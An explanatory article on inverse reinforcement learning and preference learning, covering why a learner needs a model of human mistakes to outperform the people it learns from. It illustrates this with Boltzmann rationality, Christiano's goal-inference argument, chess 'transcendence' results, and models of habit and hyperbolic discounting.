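# Mistake models in preference learning, and why a learner needs one to do better than the people it learns from

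## Inferring what a person wants from what the person does

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from their behaviour, choices, ratings or rankings. Economists do it when they estimate from purchases how much shoppers value a product. AI researchers do it when they want a machine to pursue a goal that nobody has managed to write down. This evidence is imperfect because people misjudge their options and keep to habits that no longer suit them. The inference therefore requires a mistake model, which is an assumption about how wishes turn into actions and where that process goes wrong. The mistake model matters most when a system is supposed to do better than the people it learns from.

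Much of the technical work on this problem belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a numerical score and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high one. IRL instead infers the score from behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018) define it in their survey as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which spares the engineer from specifying the score by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used motorway driving to show why that is hard. A driver balances speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. Though competent drivers, Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could write down the right weights for these.

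### States, actions, policies and rewards

For a driver going home from work, the *state* is whatever about her situation affects her next decision, in this case the stretch of road she is on. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning left at the next junction. Her *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, including on roads she rarely sees. Her *utility function*, usually called a *reward function* in machine learning, is a numerical score of outcomes or actions that represents what she wants. It might subtract one point for each minute on the road and a few more for a stressful junction.

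*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied this set-up to the roads around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. It described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. It assumed that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of those counts, so the learner has to infer only the weights.

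Since a slow turn now can save time later, the reward of the next road segment alone is a poor guide to a good action. The standard remedy is to score an action by what it leads to:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected value of the best continuation from the next state)

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal driver picks the action with the highest Q\* at every junction. In IRL, the learner is given the map and the trips made by the driver, called the *demonstrator*, and has to infer R.

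### Bayes' rule and the place of the mistake model

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the demonstrator's actions as evidence about R and applied Bayes' rule. For behaviour B,

P(R | B) ∝ P(B | R) × P(R)

The last factor is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to each reward function before observing any trips. It can include general knowledge, such as that most places on a map are neither good nor bad in themselves. The factor P(B | R) is the mistake model, which gives the probability that a person who wanted R would do B.

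Suppose a driver can take the motorway, which takes 20 minutes, or the back road, which takes 25. Before she chooses, the learner gives 80% probability to the hypothesis that she cares only about time, and 20% to the hypothesis that she dislikes the motorway as much as ten extra minutes of driving. The motorway is better for her by five minutes under the first hypothesis, and the back road is better by five under the second. She then takes the back road.

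| Assumed mistake model | Probability that she dislikes the motorway, after one trip | After five such trips |
|---|---|---|
| She always takes the route she prefers | 100% | 100% |
| She takes the route she prefers 73% of the time | 40% | 97% |
| She takes the back road from habit, whatever she prefers | 20% | 20% |

Every row uses the same trips and the same prior. A learner that assumes the driver makes no mistakes is certain of what she wants after one evening, while one that assumes she acts out of habit could watch her for a year and learn nothing about it.

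Every method of preference learning has something that plays the role of P(B | R), even if its inventors never mention mistakes. The early IRL algorithms assumed that people are optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". On that assumption, P(B | R) is zero for any R under which the demonstrator could have done better, so the learner rules out those reward functions. Too many still remain, including a reward of zero everywhere, which no observation can exclude because it makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred, of the remaining reward functions, one that distinguishes the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

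In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) made explicit the assumptions hidden in five earlier algorithms, none of them originally Bayesian. They proved that each gives the same answer as a search for the most probable reward function under a particular prior and a likelihood of the form exp(β f), where f measures how well the behaviour fits the reward function. In the version of Ng and Russell's method that uses sampled trajectories, f is the value the demonstrator achieved under the reward function minus the maximum achievable value. This is zero for a perfect demonstrator and negative otherwise, so the more value a reward function implies the demonstrator lost, the less probable it becomes.

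Some of these fit scores were first chosen to make optimisation easier, and no one had offered them as claims about people. They still imply such claims, because they determine how much a departure from the best action counts against a hypothesis about what the person wants.

### The Boltzmann formula

The most common mistake model is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a distribution in physics. A person facing options with utilities U(a) picks option a with probability

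P(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(b)), or more briefly P(a) ∝ exp(β U(a)),

where the sum runs over all the options b. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely and behaviour carries no information about wishes. As β grows very large the person almost always takes the best option, and the formula turns into the assumption of optimality.

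Between those extremes, the choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility. The odds of choosing a over b are exp(β(U(a) − U(b))) to one. The 73% driver in the table has β = 0.2 per minute, so a five-minute advantage gives odds of e to one, or about 2.7 to one. If the better route saved twenty minutes, the same β would give odds of about 55 to one. Mistakes that lose a lot of utility are therefore rare and those that lose little are common, which is a large part of the formula's appeal. The utilities and β enter only as a product, so doubling every utility and halving β changes no prediction. The formula's errors are also random slips around the best option, whereas people often err in the same direction repeatedly.

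Applying the formula to a sequence of decisions requires defining the "options", and two definitions have been in use since the 2000s. Ramachandran and Amir treated the actions available at each step as the options, with Q\* in place of U. Ziebart and colleagues treated whole routes as the options, so that a route with a higher total reward is exponentially more likely. The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same route. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first road. The whole-route version gives each route a probability of one third. The step-by-step version splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route with its own first road gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

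Ziebart and colleagues compared the two Boltzmann versions on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips held out of the training data, the most likely route under the whole-route version matched 78.8% of the distance the drivers covered, against 77.3% for the step-by-step version and 72.4% for a rule that predicted the fastest route. Most of the improvement over that rule thus came from learning what the drivers cared about besides time, and using the whole-route version instead of the step-by-step one added 1.5 percentage points.

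Researchers now apply the formula well beyond driving. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for four kinds of human feedback to a robot: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, corrections and emergency stops. It treats each one as a choice. Someone who hits the stop button, for example, is taken to have chosen the trajectory in which the robot stays where it is over the one in which it carries on. When β is very large, each piece of feedback becomes a hard constraint that the chosen trajectory has at least as much reward as the alternative.

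### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

Paul Samuelson introduced "revealed preference" in a 1938 article. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. His approach treats choices as preferences and leaves no room for error. Models of choice with a random element came from mathematical psychology, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by R. Duncan Luce from 1959 for the Boltzmann model. Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000 that again assumed optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng relaxed this assumption in 2004 to allow for a demonstrator who tries to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding".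 By 2008, Ramachandran and Amir had applied the exponential formula to single actions, and Ziebart and colleagues had applied it to whole routes. The standard account of human error had moved from no errors to random ones, and it has not changed much since. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* still describes IRL as assuming an approximately optimal human, and objects that this assumption does not fit a viewer who is sampling film genres to find out what she likes.

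### Imitating, matching and optimising

A learner can use a record of someone's behaviour in several ways, and the mistake model matters more for some than for others.

*Imitation* copies the demonstrator's policy without inferring its purpose, so nothing the demonstrator does counts as an error. Abbeel and Ng stressed a practical weakness: traffic is different every day, so a copied driving trajectory soon stops working. In their grid-world tests, the simplest imitator repeated the demonstrator's action wherever it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than a learner that inferred a reward.

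*Matching* infers a reward function but aims only to perform as well as the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's matching algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as collisions and time in each lane, with weights w. The value of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the vector of expected discounted feature totals under π. If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two policies differ in value by at most ε for any true weights whose absolute values sum to no more than one. The learner can therefore have the reward function wrong and still do about as well as the demonstrator.

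The same guarantee keeps the learner's behavior close to whatever the person did. One author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced that style, and it gave collisions a reward weight of +0.23, compared with −0.08 for the careful style. The positive weight was correct because the driver meant to hit the cars. But if the same driving had resulted from failed brakes, the algorithm would have received the same input.

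A learner that *optimises* takes the inferred reward function as its goal and looks for the policy that scores best on it, which may be one the demonstrator never thought of. Rohin Shah (2018) writes in *What is ambitious value learning?* that IRL used for imitation can at best equal human performance, while a system that is better than people at optimising what they care about could exceed it. But because such a learner acts on the reward function itself, an error in the mistake model directly affects its behaviour.

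Even a slightly wrong mistake model can make a learner do worse than its demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner unsure which of many reward functions is right minimises its expected loss by optimising their probability-weighted average. Choi and Kim tested this method on a chain of five states with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. The demonstrator made no mistakes and always headed right. But the Boltzmann likelihood allowed for mistakes, so some probability remained on reward functions under which heading right was a mistake. Including these in the average shifted the estimate so far that a learner starting at the left end would have stayed there, collecting the small reward for ever. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem still holds, but the expected loss is calculated under the assumed mistake model, and this demonstrator made fewer mistakes than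 the model allowed for.

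## Why predicting a person well does not let a learner do better than the person

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that neither more data nor a better method of prediction would be enough to make up for a wrong mistake model. He was examining a plan in which an AI system watches what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to improve the world according to them, asking questions along the way. He thought the plan promising, partly because engineers could build and test simple versions straight away. But it assumes that someone can extract a person's real values from the person's imperfect attempts to pursue them.

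### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano isolated that assumption by supposing that the learner has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He called this the easy goal inference problem, and he thought it would be very hard even when the person was making fairly simple decisions in a toy world. He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour and good copies of expert performance, and he wanted to know what would still be missing.

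A lookup table of this kind lists what the person would do in every situation. A learner that acts on it copies the person, blunders included, and a more accurate table only makes the copy closer. To do better, the learner has to depart from the table somewhere, but the table doesn't show where a departure would be an improvement. Predictive accuracy doesn't show this either, because correctly predicting a blunder raises a model's score as much as correctly predicting a good decision. The learner therefore needs a separate premise about which behaviour to drop, and it keeps all the rest. This premise is the mistake model, which Christiano calls "the main affair" rather than "an afterthought".

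He also doubted that anyone could write a good error model. The models in use treated people as rational agents with some noise added, whereas human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. Someone looking for a principled account of what the brain is optimising would most likely arrive at "reproductive success", which is the wrong answer for this purpose. He expected that describing how people depart from their goals would be no easier than modelling human behaviour completely. He thought a simple error model roughly fits narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational, but he did not expect one to fit designing a city or running a company. These are judgements about difficulty, although a later impossibility theorem made part of his doubt precise.

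Rohin Shah stated the point more generally in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. He wrote that to outperform the process that generated its data, an agent has to understand how that process makes mistakes. The process could be one person, a crowd or an older computer program. So a learner that has only human demonstrations of a task must detect the mistakes in them. A learner with some other source of information may be able to avoid this requirement.

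### Two accounts of one commuter

Suppose a commuter can drive to work over a bridge in 20 minutes or by a ring road in 15. She never times the trips, and over 100 mornings she takes the bridge 80 times and the ring road 20 times. If β is 1, the Boltzmann formula gives these four-to-one odds when the bridge seems better to her by 1.386 units of utility, since exp(1.386) is about 4.

On account 1, she likes the bridge enough to outweigh the longer trip, but on some mornings she takes the ring road by mistake. On account 2, she cares only about time and wrongly believes that the ring road takes 25 minutes. She therefore thinks the bridge is five minutes faster, when the ring road is actually five minutes faster, so her true utilities are the reverse of the ones she acts on.

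| | Account 1: she likes the bridge and sometimes slips | Account 2: she wants the faster road and is wrong about which it is |
|---|---|---|
| True utility of the bridge | 1.386 | 0 |
| True utility of the ring road | 0 | 1.386 |
| Predicted share of mornings on the bridge | 80% | 80% |
| Average utility from copying her | 1.109 | 0.277 |
| Average utility from always taking the bridge | 1.386 | 0 |
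| Average utility from always taking the ring road | 0 | 1.386 |

A learner with the right account beats her by 0.277 a morning if she likes the bridge and by 1.109 if she has misjudged the roads. A learner with the wrong account earns nothing, which is worse than copying her in either case. Another ten thousand such mornings would not help a learner choose between the two accounts, since both fit them equally well.

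The complete policy in Christiano's problem includes what she would do if someone showed her the true travel times, as well as what she does on ordinary mornings. Suppose she would take the ring road 80% of the time after seeing them. This favours account 2 if her choices are a better guide to her wishes when she has seen the times. A sceptic could answer that seeing them made her fret about minutes and spoiled a drive she used to enjoy. Most people would reasonably find that explanation less believable, but they would be relying on a view about when people choose well, which her behaviour does not supply. Similarly, a learner that asks people how they want their lives to go has to assume that they are less mistaken in their answers than in the rest of what they do.

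### Faster copies and majority votes

A copy of a person can run faster than she does, cost less and work through the night, so it can get more done than she can without anyone having to infer what she wants. But a fast copy of the commuter still picks the bridge on 80% of mornings. Extra time to think would improve its choices only if her errors came from haste, and on account 2 they come from a false belief about the ring road.

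In chess, some networks trained to copy people have made better decisions than those people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained neural networks to continue written records of games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The networks were given the moves and results, but not the players' ratings, the board or the rules. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500 (higher ratings mean stronger players). Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish to measure its strength. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, well above anyone whose games they had learned from. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that rating.

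The improvement depends on how a network turns its predictions into moves. If it draws moves with the probabilities it has learned, its play is an average over the players in the data. An average cannot exceed the best of the things averaged, and Zhang and colleagues used this to prove that such a network never outscores the best player, assuming that every player contributes equally in every position. The networks rose above their caps only at a low "temperature", a setting that shifts probability towards the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, a network nearly always plays the move it predicts to be most common, which is in effect a majority vote among the players. A weak player may do reasonably well until one bad blunder, and if players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders. In games by the 1000-cap network, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of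 winning by 2.15 percentage points on average and by over five points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The vote contains a mistake model. It treats the most common choice as the right one and the rest as noise. For the commuter, this is account 1. A low temperature picks the bridge every day, which earns 1.386 if she likes the bridge and nothing if she is wrong about the ring road. In chess, the assumption was good enough for the two weaker groups of players. To explain the failure at 1500, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with noise added. They found that moves in common positions varied less in the data sets with higher caps, which fits this explanation but is only a correlation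 across three data sets. They also caution that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the vote with invented facts and simulated experts, so that they could control which facts each expert got wrong. They corrupted a share of each expert's beliefs independently of the others and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs from these experts. When each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, the model still answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. It can do this because about 20 experts give the true answer to a question, while the other 80 give many different false ones. When answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

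Real people's errors rarely vary in this way. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a vote among them selects the misconception. If every driver in the commuter's town were wrong about the ring road in the same way, records from a thousand more drivers would only strengthen the case for the bridge.

A model can still do well, they argue, if people write more about the things they know. For two experts a and b, their condition for beating both is

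E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r_a(x) is how well expert a does on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that an example of question x in the training data came from a. The condition therefore requires that experts who are more likely to have written about a question also tend to be better on it. Lawyers, for example, probably comment on law more often and better than other people do. The condition fails on subjects where cranks write the most. It replaces the assumption that errors cancel with an assumption about who makes them, and the learner cannot check either assumption by predicting the text more accurately.

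Their third route does not require a model of mistakes. A model that learns one fact from one expert and a second fact from another can combine them to answer a question that neither expert could. If one expert knows who founded a company and the other knows where the founder was born, the model can work out where the company's founder was born. In this experiment, however, the simulated experts wrote only true statements, so the learner could do better than each expert without detecting mistakes.

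### Knowing in advance which way is better

Abbeel and Ng's matching algorithm does almost as well as the demonstrator and, as Syed and Schapire remarked in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), "almost as badly". Syed and Schapire made it possible for the learner to do better than the demonstrator by specifying beforehand whether each feature is good or bad, other things being equal. For example, they specified that speed is good and collisions are bad, but not how much each matters.

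They set the problem up as a game against an opponent who picks the weights. The learner chooses a policy π to achieve

max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ(demonstrator)]

where μ stands for the feature totals, as before, and the weights w are zero or positive and add up to one. The inner part is the learner's advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights. It can always be at least zero. It is above zero if some policy has higher totals than the demonstrator on every feature, because that policy is better whatever the true weights are.

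Syed and Schapire tried this on a simulated three-lane highway with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove as fast as possible and did not care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and go off the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching algorithm, after the fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
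| Syed and Schapire's algorithm, after the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Matching algorithm, after the bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's algorithm, after the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's algorithm, with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The learner that watched the bad driver did no better than the one that watched nobody. Its improvement over her came from the signs.

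The researchers supplied those signs, which act as a mistake model. Their algorithm would treat even the deliberate collisions in Abbeel and Ng's simulator as mistakes to correct. Few people would object to that in road safety, but it is harder to fix the sign in advance for something like solitude or risk, which some people seek and others avoid.

When the sign of a feature's weight is unknown, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Any departure from the demonstrator's feature totals then scores worse under some choice of weights, so the guaranteed advantage falls to zero and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

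Knowing the sign of each feature does not always let the learner do better than the person. If time saved is the only feature in the commuter's case, the algorithm always takes the ring road, as account 2 recommends. But if the researcher adds the view from the bridge as a second feature and marks it as good too, taking the bridge more often gives more view but saves less time, and taking it less often does the opposite. Any change from her 80/20 split makes one of the two features worse, so copying the split is the only policy guaranteed to do no worse than she does. The learner knows that she likes both views and short trips, but not whether she has traded them off correctly.

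### Goals that a program can check

In some tasks, a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, so a learner can improve by trial and error without watching people. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a proof checker determines whether a formal proof is valid. AlphaZero, trained by reinforcement learning on games against itself, far surpassed earlier champion chess engines, as Zhang and colleagues note. As of 2026, AI systems outperform most experts on many mathematical and programming problems whose answers a program can check. In such tasks, a learner can surpass people without a model of their mistakes, because someone has already specified the goal and the learner doesn't have to infer it from their preferences.

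This is an exception to the claim that a learner must model mistakes to do better than people, but not to Shah's narrower version, which covers only learners that have nothing but demonstrations. It also helps little with the tasks that prompted preference learning, where nobody has managed to write down the goal. A route planner with a clock can confirm that the ring road takes 15 minutes and choose it every morning. The commuter gains 1.386 from this if she cares only about time, and nothing if she likes the bridge. The planner's measurements are correct in both cases, but they don't settle whether the engineer was right to have it measure time. City design, one of Christiano's hard cases, has no such check that all the inhabitants would accept. Human ratings can substitute for one, since people may judge results better than they produce them, but ratings also contain errors.

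### The case for crediting everything to values

A learner could also give up on doing better than people and treat all of a person's behaviour as an expression of her values. A commenter on Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* asked what harm that would do. In that discussion, a person's planner meant the flawed procedure that turns her values into actions. The commenter accepted that the opposite mistake, attributing behaviour that expresses her values to flaws in her planner, could be terrible. For example, an AI system might observe a mother caring for her disabled child, conclude that she is trying to pass on as many genes as possible and doing it badly, and "help" her by moving resources away from the child.

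The commenter thought the opposite error, treating even her blunders as evidence of what she values, would be less disastrous. The result would be something like an upload, a digital copy of the person. It would repeat people's stupid mistakes and might lose out to rival systems, but it would not be misaligned in the usual sense.

Shah agreed with much of this. He replied that IRL credits everything to values by default, and that it then reduces to imitating a human. Those who call value learning hard accept that a learner can match people in this way. They are concerned with how to exceed human performance, presumably because competition will push developers to build systems that do. The commenter had also foreseen that rival developers would each have a reason to credit a little more behaviour to the planner, because the resulting system would act more rationally, though it might reproduce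 human values less faithfully.

The commenter's argument holds for a system that aims to behave as the person does, but not for one that infers her values from her behaviour and then optimises them. If the commuter is wrong about the ring road, a copy of her still takes it on 20% of mornings and earns 0.277. A learner that infers that she loves the bridge never takes the ring road, and might then recommend a house near the bridge. Shah added that even the safety of pure imitation is controversial. His review mentions that humans may themselves be unsafe and that perfect imitation may be too hard to achieve.

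The strength of the competitive pressure depends on how capable a learner can become through imitation. Christiano suggested in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, that imitation might take a learner well past human level, because the demonstrators can use AI systems. The learner would still do no better than its demonstrator, but a demonstrator with such help could do far better than an unaided person. He called this a big open question. He saw the main obstacle as the fact that learning to imitate someone is often harder than reaching the goal by other means.

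He illustrated the difficulty with a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star that the learner cannot collect. Abbeel and Ng's method looks for features that distinguish the human's play from the learner's, so it may reward collecting the star. The learner then spends its time trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing in its own way.

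## Choosing a mistake model

People can miss their better options because their hand slips, their attention lapses, they give in to temptation, they believe something false or they plan too few steps ahead. Each of these causes needs its own formula or procedure for P(B | R). The main alternatives to Boltzmann rationality each address one of its failures.

### Random slips

Two theoretical arguments support the Boltzmann formula. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Luce's rule, which says that a person picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the total desirability. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead supposes that a researcher knows only the average reward a person loses through her errors. Many patterns of choice would produce that loss.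 The Boltzmann formula gives the one with the highest entropy, or the most even spread, which adds no further assumption about her. Each average loss then corresponds to one value of β. For example, the driver with β = 0.2 takes the slower road on 27% of evenings when the difference is five minutes, so she loses 1.34 minutes a trip on average.

This second argument holds only if the person's average loss is all we know about her mistakes. If we also know that she keeps making the same error, the formula can't account for it. The formula suits familiar tasks in which the person can tell which option is better and occasionally fails to choose it. Even then, using it requires a strong assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person has to know the exact value of every action, which excludes anyone who is still learning what she likes.

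### Errors that repeat

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but she takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model that knows her reward function still predicts route B on the fifth day, as confidently as on the first. The model's prediction depends only on where she is now, so her earlier choices don't change it.

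If the learner doesn't know her reward function, repetition causes a different error, because the formula counts every repeat as a fresh decision. In the earlier motorway example, the learner that assumed 73% reliability was 97% sure after five trips that the driver disliked the motorway. Suppose she chose her road once, with that same reliability, and has kept to it from habit. The other four trips then add no information, and the learner should still be 40% sure, as it was after one trip.

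Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the exponential formula to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. Her past actions are now evidence of which policy she has. Suppose a commuter either takes route A on nine days in ten and route B on the rest, or does the reverse. The formula gives the first habit, which is the worse one, a 27% chance at the outset. The predicted probability that she takes route A is 32% on the first day, 71% after she has taken it once and 90% after she has taken it four times.

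They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. On all three kitchen layouts, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as an imitator trained on other people's games, although it adapted to each player within a single game of under three minutes. This result is about prediction with a known reward function. Laidlaw and Dragan expected better reward inference to follow but left that to future work. Their model also assumes that people are usually close to optimal and doesn't distinguish a habit from a preference.

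Adjusting β is simpler, but it cannot always account for systematic error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared learners that assumed β = 1, learners that first fitted β to the person, and learners that knew the person's true bias. Fitting β helped, but the fitted formula could not always describe biased behaviour accurately. The fitted value stayed about the same for short-sighted people whatever they wanted, but it varied more for over-optimistic people, so a value fitted to them on one task is less likely to suit another. The same problem arises when companies train language models on people's ratings. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods use a fixed β and so treat raters' biases as uniform noise.

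### Near-duplicate options

The Boltzmann formula's predictions also depend on how many options the learner counts. Suppose three equally good paths lead round an obstacle, one on the left and two almost identical ones on the right. The formula gives each path a third of the probability, so it predicts that two thirds of people will go right. Adding more near-copies of the right-hand path would raise that share further. This matters in robotics because the possible movements of an arm or a car form a continuum, and some kinds of movement have many more close variants than others.

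Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides each path's weight by the number of paths that resemble it:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The sum runs over every path ξ′, including ξ itself, and s measures how similar two paths are in their features. If s is 1 between the two right-hand paths and 0 between either of them and the left path, the left path's weight is divided by 1 and each right-hand path's weight by 2. The left path then gets half the probability and the others a quarter each. If the similarity between the right-hand paths is 0.5, the left path gets 43%. The step-by-step version of the Boltzmann formula makes the same correction only when the right-hand paths share their first road.

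An online experiment tested the correction on people. In a control group that chose between one left and one right path of equal length, 47.5% went left. Another 37 participants chose between the same left path and three similar paths on the right. Boltzmann rationality predicted that 23% of them would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%, both based on the control group. The actual figure was 41%. The difference from the Boltzmann prediction was statistically significant and the difference from the LESS prediction was not, though a sample of 37 could easily miss a moderate error. The participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

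The number of similar options also affects inference. A Boltzmann learner learns too little from a demonstration that has many close alternatives and too much from one that has few. In Bobu and colleagues' simulations, the Boltzmann model and LESS each inferred rewards better when the simulated person chose according to that model, so the advantage of LESS depends on whether real people choose as LESS assumes.

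They also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. The learner compared each demonstration with a random sample of other movements. For the laptop task, LESS reached more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model across small samples. This advantage disappeared at samples of 300 movements, and when the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The researchers could not measure accuracy, which would have been stronger evidence than consistency, because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions.

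LESS gives misleading results when the learner and the person disagree about which options are alike. A learner that records only length would treat a lakeside path and a motorway path of the same length as duplicates. LESS also does not address the separate problem of a learner being wrong about which options the person has. It still treats errors as random, so it would not help with the walker who takes route A every day.

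### Time inconsistency

Someone may plan to save money or go to the gym and then change her mind when the moment comes, although she has learned nothing new. Hyperbolic discounting describes this pattern. A reward r that arrives after a delay d has the present value

V = r / (1 + kd)

where k sets how quickly value falls with delay. For k = 0.2 a day, the choice between 100 dollars and 110 dollars a day later changes as the payment approaches:

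| When the 100 dollars would arrive | Value of the 100 dollars | Value of the 110 dollars a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 30 days | 14.29 | 15.28 | 110 dollars |
| In 5 days | 50.00 | 50.00 | Indifferent |
| Now | 100.00 | 91.67 | 100 dollars |

Exponential discounting multiplies value by the same factor for every day of delay, so the comparison would come out the same in every row. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that, according to earlier proofs, it is the only form of discounting that never produces such reversals. They also cite many behavioural studies in which hyperbolic discounting fits people better.

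The formula doesn't specify whether the person foresees her change of mind. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, distinguished *naive* people, who expect to keep to their present plans, from *sophisticated* people, who predict their later choices correctly. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a gym. Buying a membership, exercising and enjoying the results happen one step apart, with rewards of −1, −16 and +30, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t). Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1, more than the 0 for going home. After she buys it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

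A naive person therefore buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would do this, so she doesn't buy it. A third, whom Skalse and Abate call *resolute*, keeps to her original plan and exercises. All three have the same reward function and discounting. A learner that allowed only for random slips would probably conclude that the sophisticated person doesn't care about fitness, and that the naive one either likes owning a membership or bought it by accident.

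Foresight can move people further from their original plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin studied people who must do something exactly once. Naive people put off unpleasant tasks and do pleasant ones too soon. Sophisticated people, who foresee their own lapses, procrastinate less but do pleasant tasks even sooner, because they have less reason to hold out now if they expect to give in soon anyway.

Even a learner that has the right discount function may not find out enough to help. Compare two naive gym-goers:

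| | Buying the membership | Exercising | Benefits afterwards | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −1 | −16 | +30 | Buy and exercise |
| Second person | +1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home |

Both people value buying at +1 at the entrance and exercise at −1 once inside, so they behave identically at this gym, even if they choose by the Boltzmann formula with any value of β. But a coach who wanted to correct their impatience should push the first to exercise and leave the second alone. Skalse and Abate proved that this problem arises in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps. In these environments, each reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under a discount function with a different initial rate of decline. Observations elsewhere might still distinguish the two people, since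 only the first would care about an offer of the benefits without the exercise.

### False beliefs

The commuter who thinks the ring road takes 25 minutes may be planning well from a false belief. To model her, a learner has to infer both what she believes and what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that does this and also allows for hyperbolic discounting. It describes a person by her utilities, her beliefs about the world, her type (a consistent, naive or sophisticated planner), her discount rate k and the amount of random noise in her choices. The mistake model is then P(actions | person), and the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer all five at once.

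A program calculates P(actions | person) by simulating the person's planning. It updates her beliefs as she sees more of the world, calculates the discounted value she expects from each action, and applies the Boltzmann formula to those values. A naive planner predicts her own future choices as if she will always measure delays from today, whereas a sophisticated planner predicts that she will measure them from the moment of each choice.

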